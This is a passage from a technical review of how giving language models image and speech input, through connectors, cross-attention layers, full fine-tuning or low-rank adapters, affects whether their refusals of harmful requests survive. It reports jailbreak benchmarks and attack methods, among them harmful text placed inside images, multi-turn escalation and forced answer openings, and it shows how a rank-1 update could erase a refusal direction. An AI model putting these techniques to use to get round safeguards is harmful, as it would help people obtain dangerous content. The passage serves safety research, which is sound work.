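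The researchers then restored reasoning by training only the connector with reinforcement learning. They turned 16,384 competition mathematics problems into images, and the only text they gave the model was a request to solve the problem in the image. Half of the reward was for a correct answer, a quarter for the right format and a quarter for a non-empty reasoning block. Reasoning returned at every model size they tested. Qwen3 4B's MMMU-Pro score rose from 26.5% to 31.9%, while the scores of the 14B and 32B models, which had kept more of their reasoning, changed by about a point.

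The paper does not test refusal, so its bearing on safety is an inference. If image vectors can suppress a frozen model's reasoning, they could presumably suppress its refusals too, though training probably pushes them less strongly in that direction. Every conversation in the paper's training data skipped the reasoning, whereas ordinary conversations about pictures seldom include a harmful request. Training on ordinary conversations would weaken refusal only indirectly, by rewarding vectors that make the model more compliant in general.

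Developers could also do the opposite and train the connector to elicit refusals of harmful pictures. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues warn against relying on this because they consider any guarantee trained into the connector weak. Behavior taught through a connector acts like an instruction in the prompt, and a stronger instruction through the same channel can override it.

### Refusal tests with images

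Direct tests of refusal in frozen-backbone models are scarce. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on language models, includes InstructBLIP, which connects an encoder to a frozen chat model called Vicuna. *HarmBench* reports that InstructBLIP refuses direct requests for egregious behavior, although the model's developers took no specific safety measures. This would be expected if Vicuna's refusals had survived. But *HarmBench* reports the same of LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, whose developers did train the language model, so the result doesn't show that freezing helped.

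*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2023) reports attack success rates (ASR) for MiniGPT-4, which also uses a frozen Vicuna. For typed questions about illegal activity, the ASR was 0%. It rose to between 6.2% and 17.5%, depending on the kind of image, when the harmful phrase was moved into an image and the typed question referred to "this product" instead. For fraud, it rose from 0% to between 3.9% and 18.2%. Some of the increase may come from the rewording, but the pattern fits a model with good retention and incomplete transfer.

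LLaVA-1.5-7B did much worse, with its ASR for illegal activity rising from 5.3% to 79.4% when the image showed the harmful phrase in writing. MiniGPT-4 may have done better because it failed to read the phrase, not because its backbone was frozen. Zhang and colleagues list its score on MME's text-reading questions as 83 out of 200, and guessing would earn about 75.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the connector causes the unsafe answers, since its training data usually contains no safety examples. Their evidence is that LLaVA-1.5 mostly refused or gave warnings when a harmful question came with an unrelated picture, but often answered when the picture was relevant. This comparison can't isolate the connector's role, because training LLaVA-1.5 also changed its language model. Unrelated pictures also pass through the connector, so its involvement alone can't explain the difference.

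### Refusal tests with speech

Speech connectors, such as Llama 3's, work in much the same way. In *VoiceBench*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024) gave voice assistants 520 harmful instructions, first as text and then as synthetic speech. One of the systems has no connector and instead transcribes the recording and passes the words to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| System | Refusals of typed requests | Refusals of spoken requests |
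|---|---|---|
| Transcription, then Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 96.5% | 98.1% |
| DiVA | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| VITA | 95.2% | 26.7% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 98.5% | 11.4% |

Every system refused nearly all the typed requests, so the last two columns differ mainly because of transfer. The transcribing system refused spoken requests at least as often as typed ones, presumably because its language model receives only words. However, a transcript omits the speaker's tone and any other sounds.

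The systems in the table differ in many ways besides whether their backbones were frozen, so the table can't isolate the effect of freezing. LLaMA-Omni's backbone had almost certainly changed. It started from the same Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the transcribing system, and an unchanged backbone would have matched that system's score on the benchmark's typed tasks under the same conditions. LLaMA-Omni averaged 74.3 on those tasks, compared with 81.4 for the transcribing system. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to LLaMA-Omni's additional training.

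Chen and colleagues identified refusals by keyword matching, so an assistant that misheard a request and rambled would count as having failed to refuse. But poor comprehension can't be the whole explanation, because DiVA and LLaMA-Omni scored about the same on spoken open-ended questions (3.67 and 3.70 out of 5), while their refusal rates differ by 87 percentage points.

The choice of target answers during training may matter more. A developer could have the frozen backbone reply to written transcripts, then use those replies as the targets for the spoken versions. If the transcripts included harmful requests, the targets would include refusals, and the connector would learn to elicit them.

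### Are connectors too weak for good vision?

Few developers would freeze the backbone for exact retention if doing so led to poor vision. Early results were discouraging. BLIP-2 scored 34.0% and MiniGPT-4 27.6% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, and researchers commonly blamed the connector's limited capacity. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues revisited the question with GLM-5.2 and Nemotron-3-Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, and ran each test with and without the images.

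| Test | Random guessing | GLM-5.2, no image | GLM-5.2, with image | Nemotron, no image | Nemotron, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4% | 63.6% | 71.4% | 60.9% | 67.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2% | 42.3% | 56.8% | 39.7% | 56.9% |
| BLINK, one image | 41.9% | 41.7% | 50.9% | 41.2% | 56.6% |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% | 38.1% | 46.9% |

GLM-5.2 scored 71.4% on MMMU, more than twice BLIP-2's score, but it scored 63.6% without the images. Images matter more on MMMU-Pro, where they raised GLM-5.2's score by 14.5 points and that of its successor, GLM-5.3, by 21.0 (from 41.9% to 62.9%). A small connector can evidently give a frozen model a good deal of useful visual information.

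The size of the language model also matters. With connectors of about the same size, trained the same way, MMMU-Pro scores rose from 31.9% for Qwen3 4B to 45.3% for Qwen3 14B, then leveled off at 43.4% for the 32B model. The early systems may therefore have scored poorly partly because their language models were weak. On BLINK's single-image tasks, which depend more on perception than on knowledge, larger language models helped less.

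GLM-5.2 still did very poorly on questions about several images. Seeing the images raised its score by only 1.8 points, and 44.5% of its responses contained no usable answer, compared with 1.7% when it saw no images. The connector had been trained on only one image at a time, so the training data may be at fault. To test whether a connector could learn such tasks, the researchers trained it further on 1,000 examples of matching points between two images. The score on the corresponding BLINK task rose from 26.2% to 56.4%, and the average on the other tasks did not fall.

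That result is strong evidence against a fixed limit on what the connector can convey, but it doesn't show that the original problem is solved. For this test, the researchers pasted each question's pictures into a single image and compared the probabilities of the answer choices, so the model never had to handle separate images or write a usable answer. Other skills were also harder to teach. Accuracy on held-out examples fell from 22.2% to 19.4% when the task was to match parts of objects by their function.

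The study also includes no version of GLM-5.2 with unfrozen weights, so the effect of freezing on performance at this scale is unknown. In Laurençon and colleagues' much smaller connector model, unfreezing improved performance by about nine points. Wang and colleagues' frozen design outperformed the unfrozen alternative, but only when it had eight extra layers.

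## Cross-attention layers inserted into the language model

Developers can add new layers between the backbone's existing ones that let the text use information from the image, instead of placing the image's vectors among the word vectors as a connector does. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) introduced the version that many later models build on.

### What the new layer computes

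When the text reaches one of the new layers, each token has a current vector, h. The encoder has also supplied a set of image features, which are vectors describing the picture. The layer multiplies h by a trained matrix to get a query, q. It multiplies each image feature by two other trained matrices to get a key, kⱼ, and a value, uⱼ. The better the query matches a key, the more weight that feature receives:

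wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in the query vector. The weights sum to one, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of the values, Σ wⱼuⱼ, usually multiplied by one more trained matrix. The backbone's ordinary attention works the same way, except that its keys and values come from the text, as its queries do.

The layer then adds its output to the text vector through a gate:

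h' = h + tanh(a) × CrossAttention(h, image)

The gate a is a single trained number for each layer, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. As in LLaMA-Adapter, the gate starts at zero, so at first h' equals h and the extended model computes exactly what the backbone did.

Suppose training has moved a to 0.5, h is (2, −1), and the image has only two features. If their scaled match scores are 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. With values of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cross-attention output is (0.88, 0.12). The gate multiplies this by tanh(0.5), which is 0.46, so the layer adds about (0.41, 0.06) and h' becomes (2.41, −0.94). The token's new vector is still close to the old one but now includes some information about the image.

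The new layers can still learn when the gate starts at zero, because a small change in the gate's parameter *a* immediately changes the output. The attention matrices receive no gradient until the gate has moved, because a gate of zero multiplies their output by zero. In a 3-billion-parameter Flamingo model, Alayrac and colleagues found that the gates opened quickly in all 24 new layers. Removing the gates made training unstable and lowered the model's overall score on image and video tasks from 70.7 to 66.5.

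### Why typed prompts can skip the layers

The added layers don't change how the model processes text-only prompts, because these prompts supply no image features. Cross-attention has nothing to attend to, and the software can skip the layer. The gate alone wouldn't prevent a change, since after training it keeps its learned value whether or not the prompt includes an image.

The software must also skip everything else that was added with the cross-attention layer. In Flamingo, each cross-attention step is followed by a second gated step that transforms each text vector separately. This second step doesn't need an image, so it would alter text-only prompts if it weren't skipped. *NVLM* describes the usual arrangement, in which the gates are on for image tasks and off for text-only tasks. If the backbone is also frozen, the model keeps its text-only behavior exactly, for the same reason as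 with a frozen-backbone connector.

As with a connector, the guarantee no longer holds once a conversation contains an image. In Flamingo, each text token cross-attends only to the most recent image before it, and text before the first image cross-attends to none. Information from earlier images can still reach later text through the backbone's self-attention.

### How this differs from putting images in the word sequence

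With cross-attention, the backbone's own layers never process image vectors. They receive only text vectors that the new layers have already altered.

Cross-attention saves computation because the sequence stays short. *NVLM* compares both designs on a 34-billion-parameter language model, with each image cut into seven tiles. The connector version processed 2,816 positions per example, compared with 1,024 for the cross-attention version. On the same 128 processors, the cross-attention version trained on 50.6 examples per second and the connector version on 28.8.

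But the new layers are large. The biggest Flamingo model has 10 billion parameters in its inserted layers and 70 billion in its frozen language model. Cross-attention layers added about 100 billion parameters to Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion. The connectors that Lee, O'Neill and colleagues trained for much the same purpose had about 50 million.

The difference probably matters for transfer. A connector can affect a refusal only through the vectors it supplies at the start, which the frozen layers then process. Cross-attention layers directly change the vectors of the user's words at many depths, including late layers, where Guo and colleagues saw refusal words become more probable than compliant ones. They therefore have more opportunity to override or strengthen a refusal as it forms. Which they do presumably depends on their training data.

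### From Flamingo to Llama 3

Alayrac and colleagues built Flamingo on Chinchilla, DeepMind's text-only language model, in three sizes. They froze Chinchilla and the image encoder, and used pictures, videos and text from the web to train the new layers and a small network that condenses each image or video into 64 vectors.

They also tried training Chinchilla's weights instead of freezing them. The 3-billion-parameter model's overall score fell from 70.7 to 62.7, which they attribute to catastrophic forgetting. Freezing the weights also worked better than training them with Chinchilla's original text data mixed in, an early use of rehearsal. The scores come from image and video tasks, so they measure forgetting only indirectly, and they can't show anything about refusals because Chinchilla had no safety training to lose.

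Meta's Llama 3 work applied the design to a language model that did have safety training. The weights that changed differed between stages:

| Stage | Training material | What Meta trained | What stayed frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image pretraining | About 6 billion image–text pairs, then about 500 million selected images at higher resolution | Image encoder and cross-attention layers | The pretrained language model |
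| Video pretraining | Videos with text | New video layers | Everything else |
| Fine-tuning on images | Questions and conversations about images | Image encoder and cross-attention layers | The instruction-tuned language model |
| Preference training on images | Pairs of better and worse answers | Vision layers | The instruction-tuned language model |

Meta pretrained the cross-attention layers on billions of images with a language model that only continues text. Before fine-tuning, Meta replaced that model with the version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which had learned to refuse without seeing any images. The cross-attention layers and the new model first worked together during fine-tuning and preference training, so the transfer of refusals to requests with images depended heavily on the examples used in those stages.

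Meta's safety work on the image data was mostly filtering. Meta scanned the training images for child sexual abuse material, removed sexual and violent image–text pairs, and blurred faces. It also tested the model on human-written prompts that referred to an attached image. Filtering should make the model less likely to produce harmful material, but it could also leave the new layers with little training on harmful images, for which refusals would be needed.

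### The released Llama 3.2 Vision models

In September 2024, Meta released two models of this kind, with 11 and 90 billion parameters. The model card, Meta's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, describes both as Llama 3.1 with a separately trained set of cross-attention layers. It reports supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback for helpfulness and safety. The card lists computing time for both steps, so the vision models evidently had their own post-training rather than only inheriting Llama 3.1's. This post-training was brief, taking 1,120 processor-hours for the smaller model and 5,120 for the larger, less than half a percent of each model's total.

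The card's architecture description doesn't specify whether the language model stayed frozen during those steps. *Llama Herd Expands*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta froze Llama 3.1 and fine-tuned only the new parts, and that Llama 3.2 Vision therefore responds to typed prompts exactly as Llama 3.1 does. This agrees with Meta's earlier procedure. It would be easy to check by comparing the two models' next-token probabilities, since both sets of weights are public.

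If the backbone was frozen, any safety training with images could change only the encoder and the cross-attention layers. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* cites Meta's model card for the 90-billion-parameter model and describes such training as using many machine-generated examples meant to make the model more robust against adversarial images and attempts to bypass its safeguards. The new layers may therefore have learned to trigger the backbone's refusals, much as a connector could.

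### What freezing costs

*NVLM* provides the most direct evidence on freezing. It describes a cross-attention model, NVLM-X, whose 34-billion-parameter version is built on a fine-tuned Yi model and whose 72-billion-parameter version is built on Qwen2-72B-Instruct. Both have ten inserted layers. Nvidia's researchers froze the language model while they pretrained those layers. During fine-tuning, they either kept it frozen or trained it along with the new layers.

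| Image test | 34B, frozen | 34B, unfrozen | 72B, frozen | 72B, unfrozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 51.6 | 54.0 | 54.4 | 57.4 |
| MathVista (mathematics with pictures) | 51.8 | 59.2 | 60.6 | 64.6 |
| VQAv2 (everyday photographs) | 83.8 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 85.2 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 63.4 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 66.1 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 72.4 | 79.6 | 76.2 | 84.2 |
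| TextVQA (writing in photographs) | 72.4 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 80.2 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 74.4 | 79.4 | 76.2 | 82.9 |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 73.2 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 82.9 |

Unfreezing raised the average score on these tests by 4.5 points in the smaller model and 4.1 in the larger. Scores on everyday photographs and scenes hardly changed, while those on diagrams, charts and documents rose by 5 to 8 points. The frozen 72B model performed about as well as the unfrozen 34B one, so a developer who freezes the backbone may need a much larger model to get the same results.

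The frozen models are worse at reading text in images, so they could also look safer than the unfrozen ones in tests where the harmful request is written in the image.

These results seem to contradict Flamingo's, in which unfreezing made image performance worse, but differences between the experiments could explain this. For Flamingo, Alayrac and colleagues unfroze a 1.4-billion-parameter language model while training on web data. NVLM's language models were at least 24 times larger, and the researchers unfroze them only for fine-tuning on carefully selected examples, including a lot of text. Laurençon and colleagues' result was between these two, with their cross-attention model improving only slightly with low-rank adapters.

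### What the unfrozen model kept

*NVLM* gives text scores for the unfrozen 72B model but not for the frozen one, which by design should match its backbone.

| Model | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (harder mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct, the backbone | 82.3 | 91.1 | 59.7 | 86.0 | 79.8 |
| NVLM-X 72B, unfrozen | 81.4 | 91.8 | 70.6 | 85.2 | 82.3 |

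The average rose by 2.5 points, but nearly all of the increase came from MATH. General knowledge and programming each fell by almost a point. The unfrozen model's behavior on typed prompts had therefore changed, mostly for the better on these tests, whereas a frozen model's would have stayed the same.

The researchers attribute the good text scores to the text-only examples in the fine-tuning data, which covered general conversation, mathematics and programming. They had used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to improve the answers. LLaVA-OneVision 72B, a connector model with the same Qwen2 backbone, also had text in its training data, but its average still fell by 6.3 points. *NVLM* attributes the difference to data quality, though the two models also differ in other ways.

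None of the four text tests measures refusal, and none of the listed text datasets was made specifically for safety. Some of the general conversations probably contain refusals, but most of the examples presumably show an assistant complying. Fine-tuning on such harmless examples has removed refusals from other models while leaving their general knowledge mostly intact. A high average on knowledge, mathematics and programming is therefore poor evidence that the unfrozen model kept its safety behavior.

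### The exception in SafeMT

In *SafeMT*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of 17 models, including both Llama 3.2 Vision models. Their benchmark consists mainly of conversations that lead up to a harmful request about an image. In a smaller experiment, they took questions from MM-SafetyBench, replaced each image with a detailed description written by another vision-language model, and asked the models to answer from the description. Every open model except Llama-3.2-90B-Vision gave a higher share of safe answers with the descriptions than with the images.

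The 11-billion-parameter Llama model also has cross-attention layers and a frozen backbone, but it followed the usual pattern. This is strong evidence that the architecture alone does not explain why the larger model was an exception.

Size alone doesn't explain it well either. On single harmful prompts with an image, the larger Llama had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than the smaller one (10.7% vs. 15.9%). But Gemma 3 27B did slightly worse than Gemma 3 4B (20.5% vs. 18.0%), and Qwen2.5-VL 72B did slightly worse than the 7B version (21.8% vs. 20.8%). The safety training with images may have worked better in the larger Llama, perhaps because its backbone already had more reliable refusals for the new layers to trigger, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

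The comparison also cannot show why a model is no safer with text than with images. The model may be unusually safe with images or unusually unsafe with text. The written descriptions may also have made the harm more or less obvious than it was in the pictures. The experiment does not directly measure retention, which would require giving the same text prompts to Llama 3.1.

Safety scores also depend on how a safe answer is defined. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge, which matched human labels on 89% of a sample of answers. For financial, legal and health questions, the judging criteria required a safe answer to say that it wasn't professional advice. A model that routinely adds this disclaimer to its answers about images would score well even if it seldom refused.

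### Longer conversations

Both Llama models' ASRs rose as conversations grew longer. The table compares them with InternVL3-78B, which uses a connector and had the next-lowest ASR on single prompts. The larger Llama's lead over the other two models widened up to four turns, then narrowed in longer conversations.

| Model | One prompt | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
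| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 15.9% | 33.0% | 44.9% | 45.7% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 10.7% | 19.1% | 30.2% | 35.3% | 42.2% |
| InternVL3-78B | 12.7% | 22.1% | 39.5% | 38.2% | 43.4% |

The larger Llama had the lowest ASR of all 17 models at every length, but after eight turns its ASR was only about one point below InternVL3-78B's. The smaller Llama had a higher ASR than InternVL3-78B at every length. Cross-attention models therefore don't form a distinctly safer group in these results.

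The images may not be the main cause of the rise. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues paired four-turn conversations with pictures of random noise. The larger Llama's ASR was 15.8%, compared with 8.8% for single harmful prompts with an image. The smaller Llama's was 32.5%, compared with 13.7%. A noise image contains nothing harmful, so the conversation probably accounts for much of the increase. If Llama 3.1 is just as easy to mislead over several typed turns, freezing the backbone would preserve that weakness along with the model's refusals.

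The NVLM models would allow a cleaner test of the architecture because Nvidia built a connector model, a cross-attention model and a hybrid from the same backbone, encoder and training data. Giving all three the same harmful requests, as text and as images, would show how much the way images enter the language model affects its safety behavior. Adding the frozen version of NVLM-X would separate the effect of the new layers from the effect of training the original ones.

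## Changing the language model's own weights: full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Developers who want a model to read charts and documents well usually let the language model's weights change. They can train all of the weights, which is full fine-tuning, or add a low-rank update to the weight matrices. In both cases, typed prompts normally pass through altered weights, so the architecture no longer guarantees that the model keeps its learned safety behavior, and developers have to test whether it does.

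### Full fine-tuning on harmless data

Lee and colleagues ran the clearest test of full fine-tuning. They extended Llama 2 Chat 7B, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, using the recipe for LLaVA 1.5, a widely used connector model. They first trained the connector alone, then trained it together with the entire language model for one pass through a set of questions and answers about images. They kept the image encoder frozen throughout.

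To test whether harmful training examples were the cause, they screened the text with Llama Guard 3 and the pictures with a detector for sexual images, and removed anything either one flagged. The attack success rate (ASR) on typed requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, climbing as training continued. Some harmful examples may have passed the filters, but probably too few to explain an increase of that size.

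The 54.4% average combines two tests of unequal difficulty. On SorryBench, a set of unsafe requests, ASR roughly quadrupled, from 6.5% to 26.2%. On WildJailbreak, which draws on tactics people use to get around refusals, it rose from 10.9% to 58.1%. Judging from these figures, WildJailbreak has nearly 90% of the weight in the average, which therefore considerably understates how safe the extended model was with ordinary harmful requests.

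Its other abilities hardly changed. Its average score on seven tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and multilingual understanding was 51.4% both before and after the extension, and no score changed by more than three points. This supports the view that refusals are easier to erase than general abilities. The comparison is imperfect, because most of these tests require only a short answer, while a refusal depends on how the model begins a free-form reply.

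Harmful requests that came with images succeeded 96.2% of the time, averaged over three tests. Llama 2 Chat couldn't accept images before the extension, so this figure measures how poorly its safety behavior transferred to images, not how much of that behavior it forgot.

The results were similar with Vicuna 7B as the backbone. ASR on typed requests rose from 11.6% to 58.7%, and ASR with images was 97.3%. But over-refusal fell only from 27.3% to 25.3%, whereas Llama 2's had dropped by 48 points. A model can evidently become much less safe without becoming much more willing to answer harmless questions that sound alarming. The Vicuna experiment is weaker evidence about the role of harmful data, however, because its four scores are identical to those Lee and colleagues list for the public LLaVA 1.5 7B. The scores may therefore come from the released model, whose training data nobody had filtered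 in this way.

### What changed inside the model

Lee and colleagues also gave the original and extended versions of Llama 2 Chat the same harmful questions and compared their activations at the last token position in each layer. Cosine similarity was close to 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and about 0.2 in deeper layers. Earlier research had identified layers 6 to 14 as important for recognizing and refusing harmful requests, so they suggest that the extension disrupted these layers.

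The measurements can't establish this by themselves. The paper's abstract refers to an analysis of weights, but the paper compares activations. Each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so changing the weights of layer 3 alters the activations of layer 10 even if layer 10's own weights stay the same. Activations in the last layers will also differ whenever one model is about to refuse and the other to comply, whichever layers caused the difference. Since all the questions were harmful, it's also unclear whether the activations changed any less on harmless ones.

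Better evidence comes from an experiment in which freezing layers 6 to 14 during the extension reduced the damage more than freezing other layers did.

They also trained the extended model further, once on conversations about images and once on safety examples. On harmful questions, the activations of the version trained on image conversations stayed close to those of the starting model, while the safety-trained version's similarity to that model fell to nearly 0.7 in the upper layers. They conclude that the two kinds of training change the model in divergent ways. But only the safety examples taught the model to answer these questions differently, so one would expect them to change its activations more even if the two kinds of training hardly interfered with each other.

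### Three vision models and their backbones

Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues compared three released models with the language models they were built on in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (2024). The pairs were LLaVA 1.5 and Vicuna 13B, Qwen-VL-Chat and Qwen-Chat 7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 and InternLM2-Chat 7B. They asked 40 questions on prohibited subjects, first alone and then after each of four jailbreak prompts, which are texts written to stop a model from refusing. They labeled all 1,800 answers by hand.

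Each vision model gave harmful answers more often than its backbone. The gap between LLaVA and Vicuna was the largest, at 27.5 percentage points with the jailbreak prompts and 6 points without them. The 6-point gap is only two or three answers out of 40 plain questions, so the evidence of forgetting is much stronger for jailbreaks than for plain questions.

The vision models always received an image, so the experiment doesn't measure pure retention. One condition used a plain white picture to stand in for text-only use, but a blank picture can itself change a model's refusal rate. In this experiment, the models gave more harmful answers to jailbreak prompts when the picture was blank than when it was relevant, but the reverse was true for other prompts.

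The three models join images to text in different ways, but they differ in too many other ways for the results to show how those designs rank on safety. LLaVA's backbone has 13 billion parameters and the other two have 7 billion. The backbones had different safety training, and their developers disclosed few details of it. The image training data also differed, and only LLaVA kept its encoder frozen at every stage. Some of the backbones may also have been trained on the jailbreak prompts. Any of these differences could explain LLaVA's larger gap. Comparing each extended model with the language model it was built from is more informative, since it shows that the extended model became less safe.

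### How a low-rank adapter changes a matrix

Full fine-tuning of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many developers use low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. They keep each original weight matrix W fixed and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W' = W + BA

Suppose W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the example size in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024). It contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096. Together they contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many as W. One of the two matrices starts at zero, so W' equals W when training begins. Most software also multiplies BA by a fixed scaling factor.

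For an input vector x, the adapted matrix produces Wx + B(Ax). The product Ax is a list of 16 numbers, each measuring how far x points in one direction. B multiplies each number by a corresponding output vector and adds up the results. The adapter can therefore respond to only 16 features of its input and change the output only by combinations of those 16 vectors.

The rank doesn't limit how many of the original weights effectively change. For example, if B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (3, 4), the adapter has rank 1, but the product of B and A has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), so all four entries of W change. Similarly, a rank-16 adapter can alter all 16.8 million entries of the larger matrix. The rank doesn't limit the size of the change either, because B and A can contain numbers of any size.

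After training, developers can keep BA separate or add it to W and store only W'. Adding it saves computation, but every prompt then passes through the changed weights.

### Why a small update can remove refusals

Refusal can depend on very few directions, and a low-rank adapter is well suited to changing a few directions. Let r be a refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The following update removes that direction from everything a matrix W produces:

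W' = W − r(rᵀW)

This is a low-rank update of rank 1, with B = −r and A = rᵀW. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it takes 8,192 numbers, 0.05% as many as W contains. Arditi and colleagues nearly eliminated refusals in 13 models by removing one direction from their activations. Rank-1 adapters on every matrix that writes to those activations could have much the same effect.

Image training isn't designed to produce this update, so the calculation shows only that low rank doesn't prevent it. Whether ordinary training leads to such an update depends on the data, as with full fine-tuning.

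Experiments that add refusals also suggest that a low-rank update is enough to change refusal behavior. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes safety training for models that had learned to reason but rarely refused requests. Across three model sizes and two architectures, low-rank adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and preserved more of their reasoning ability. If a low-rank update can add refusals without much effect on other abilities, a different one can presumably remove them just as selectively.

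The size of the update matters too. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) analyzes a simplified attention model with a low-rank change to its weights. Its results suggest that there is little forgetting until the change passes a certain size, when forgetting rises fairly sharply. The number of layers had a similar effect. The size and direction of an update determine the damage, and neither can be inferred from the number of trained parameters.

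### Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning on the same data

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA 1.5. They gave the same text-only prompts to the extended models and their Vicuna backbones, so the comparison measures retention directly.

They also used Llama Guard to find harmful material in LLaVA's training data. It flagged 247 examples, including sexual content, insults aimed at religions and jailbreak prompts. They removed these and retrained each model. The first three results columns in the table are ASRs. The "forced opening" is an instruction to begin the answer with "Absolutely, here's". Helpfulness is the average of two text benchmarks, MMLU and AlpacaEval.

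| Model | AdvBench, plain requests | AdvBench, forced opening | XSTest, unsafe questions | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, the backbone | 3.28% | 69.42% | 9.5% | 55.5 |
| LLaVA 7B, full fine-tuning | 6.45% | 78.27% | 26.5% | 49.0 |
| LLaVA 7B, LoRA | 10.62% | 82.31% | 31.0% | 46.8 |
| LLaVA 7B, full fine-tuning, cleaned data | 5.77% | 73.27% | 22.5% | 50.4 |
| LLaVA 7B, LoRA, cleaned data | 5.96% | 75.96% | 21.5% | 49.6 |
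| Vicuna 13B, the backbone | 0.38% | 49.81% | 5.5% | 58.9 |
| LLaVA 13B, full fine-tuning | 2.12% | 74.23% | 10.0% | 54.0 |
| LLaVA 13B, LoRA | 4.42% | 82.69% | 14.5% | 53.6 |
| LLaVA 13B, full fine-tuning, cleaned data | 1.73% | 63.46% | 6.5% | 55.0 |
| LLaVA 13B, LoRA, cleaned data | 0.96% | 63.27% | 10.5% | 54.4 |

When trained on the original data, models tuned with LoRA were less safe than fully fine-tuned models on every test and at both model sizes. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from small amounts of data and therefore learned more from the few harmful examples.

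The results with cleaned data mostly support this explanation. On plain AdvBench requests, the gap between the two 7B models shrank from about four points to 0.19 points, a difference of roughly one answer in 500. LoRA was slightly safer than full fine-tuning at 13B.

The exception is XSTest at 13B, where cleaning the data lowered the ASR of both models by about four points. LoRA was still worse by 4.0 points, compared with 4.5 before, so the flagged examples can't explain that gap. But the remaining gap could easily be chance, since it amounts to eight answers on the test's 200 unsafe questions and there is only one score for each setting.

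Every extended model in the table had a higher ASR than its backbone on all three tests, even after the cleaning. Training the language model on image data at all mattered more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

Unlike Llama 2 Chat in the earlier experiment, these models also lost general ability. Their helpfulness fell by about five to nine points at 7B and by about four to five at 13B. MiniGPT-v2, which uses LoRA on Llama 2 Chat 7B, lost some safety but little helpfulness. Its ASR on plain AdvBench requests was 19.04%, compared with 0% for its backbone, and its helpfulness fell by 1.1 points.

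The absolute figures depend heavily on the test. Lee and colleagues report a text ASR of 58.7% for LLaVA 1.5 7B, about nine times the 6.45% in the table. They used mostly jailbreak prompts and judged the answers with Llama Guard 3, while Zong and colleagues used plain requests and counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

### Rank and learning rate

The finding that LoRA can be less safe seems to conflict with the title of *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics, using either raw text or example answers. They measured forgetting with common-sense and science questions, so a higher score in the table means less forgetting.

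| New training | Score after full fine-tuning | Score after LoRA | LoRA rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, raw text | 54.5% | 61.7% | 256 |
| Programming, example answers | 41.4% | 50.9% | 64 |
| Mathematics, raw text | 61.3% | 61.6% | 256 |
| Mathematics, example answers | 55.9% | 56.7% | 256 |

LoRA preserved much more than full fine-tuning after training on programming, but hardly any more after training on mathematics. Higher ranks generally led to both more learning and more forgetting. When trained on example answers for programming, LoRA models of rank 16 and 64 solved 35.8% and 41.7% of the HumanEval problems after four passes through the data. A rank-256 model solved 49.8%, matching the best fully fine-tuned model (49.7%) while forgetting less. For training on example answers in mathematics, full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

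These results don't measure refusals, because the starting model was the base Llama 2 model, not the chat version with safety training. They are also compatible with the LLaVA results, since a method can preserve common sense better on average and still be more sensitive to a few harmful examples.

LoRA's advantage also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. According to *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, even when both fit the new task equally well, but it caused more at large learning rates.

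The proposed reason is that LoRA often adds new directions that a weight matrix amplifies strongly, which the paper calls intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning leaves the strongest directions largely as they were. When the researchers weakened the intruder dimensions after training, the models recovered much of their original language ability with little loss on the new task. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* also notes that intruder dimensions can be expected to accumulate over several rounds of training. This could matter for vision-language models, which developers often train in stages and users may fine-tune again.

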